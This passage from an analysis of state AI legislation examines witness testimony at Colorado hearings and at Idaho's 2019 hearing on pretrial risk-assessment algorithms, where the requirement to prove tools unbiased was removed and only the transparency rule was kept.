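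Colorado's record is consistent with this. In 2021, insurers and business groups opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while consumer and civil rights groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill. The two bills differed in too many other ways to attribute the extra Republican votes to the academics.

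A 2019 hearing in Idaho shows more clearly what a witness with a stake in the outcome can contribute. A House committee was considering a bill on the algorithms that states were adopting to score defendants before trial, as an alternative to cash bail. The bill required tools to be proven free of bias and their records to be open to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. Jeff Clayton supported it on behalf of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry depends on cash bail. He attacked "black box technology" and called transparency the most important part of the bill. Mark Manweiler, representing the state's criminal defence lawyers, opposed it. He argued that cash bail was the real injustice and that bias in algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem".

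Clayton's side had an obvious commercial motive, but he was right about secrecy, as Eric Loomis had found in Wisconsin. His advice on what the law should contain was worse. He told the committee that transparency mattered whether or not anyone solved racial bias, and that academics could work on bias once the systems were open. The sponsor also settled for transparency, and legislators removed the requirement to show that tools were unbiased. The bill then passed unanimously.

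Open records let a defendant see how much weight a tool gives each factor. But a completely open tool can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another, as the three-rule list from Florida did, and the amended Idaho bill no longer required anyone to check for that.
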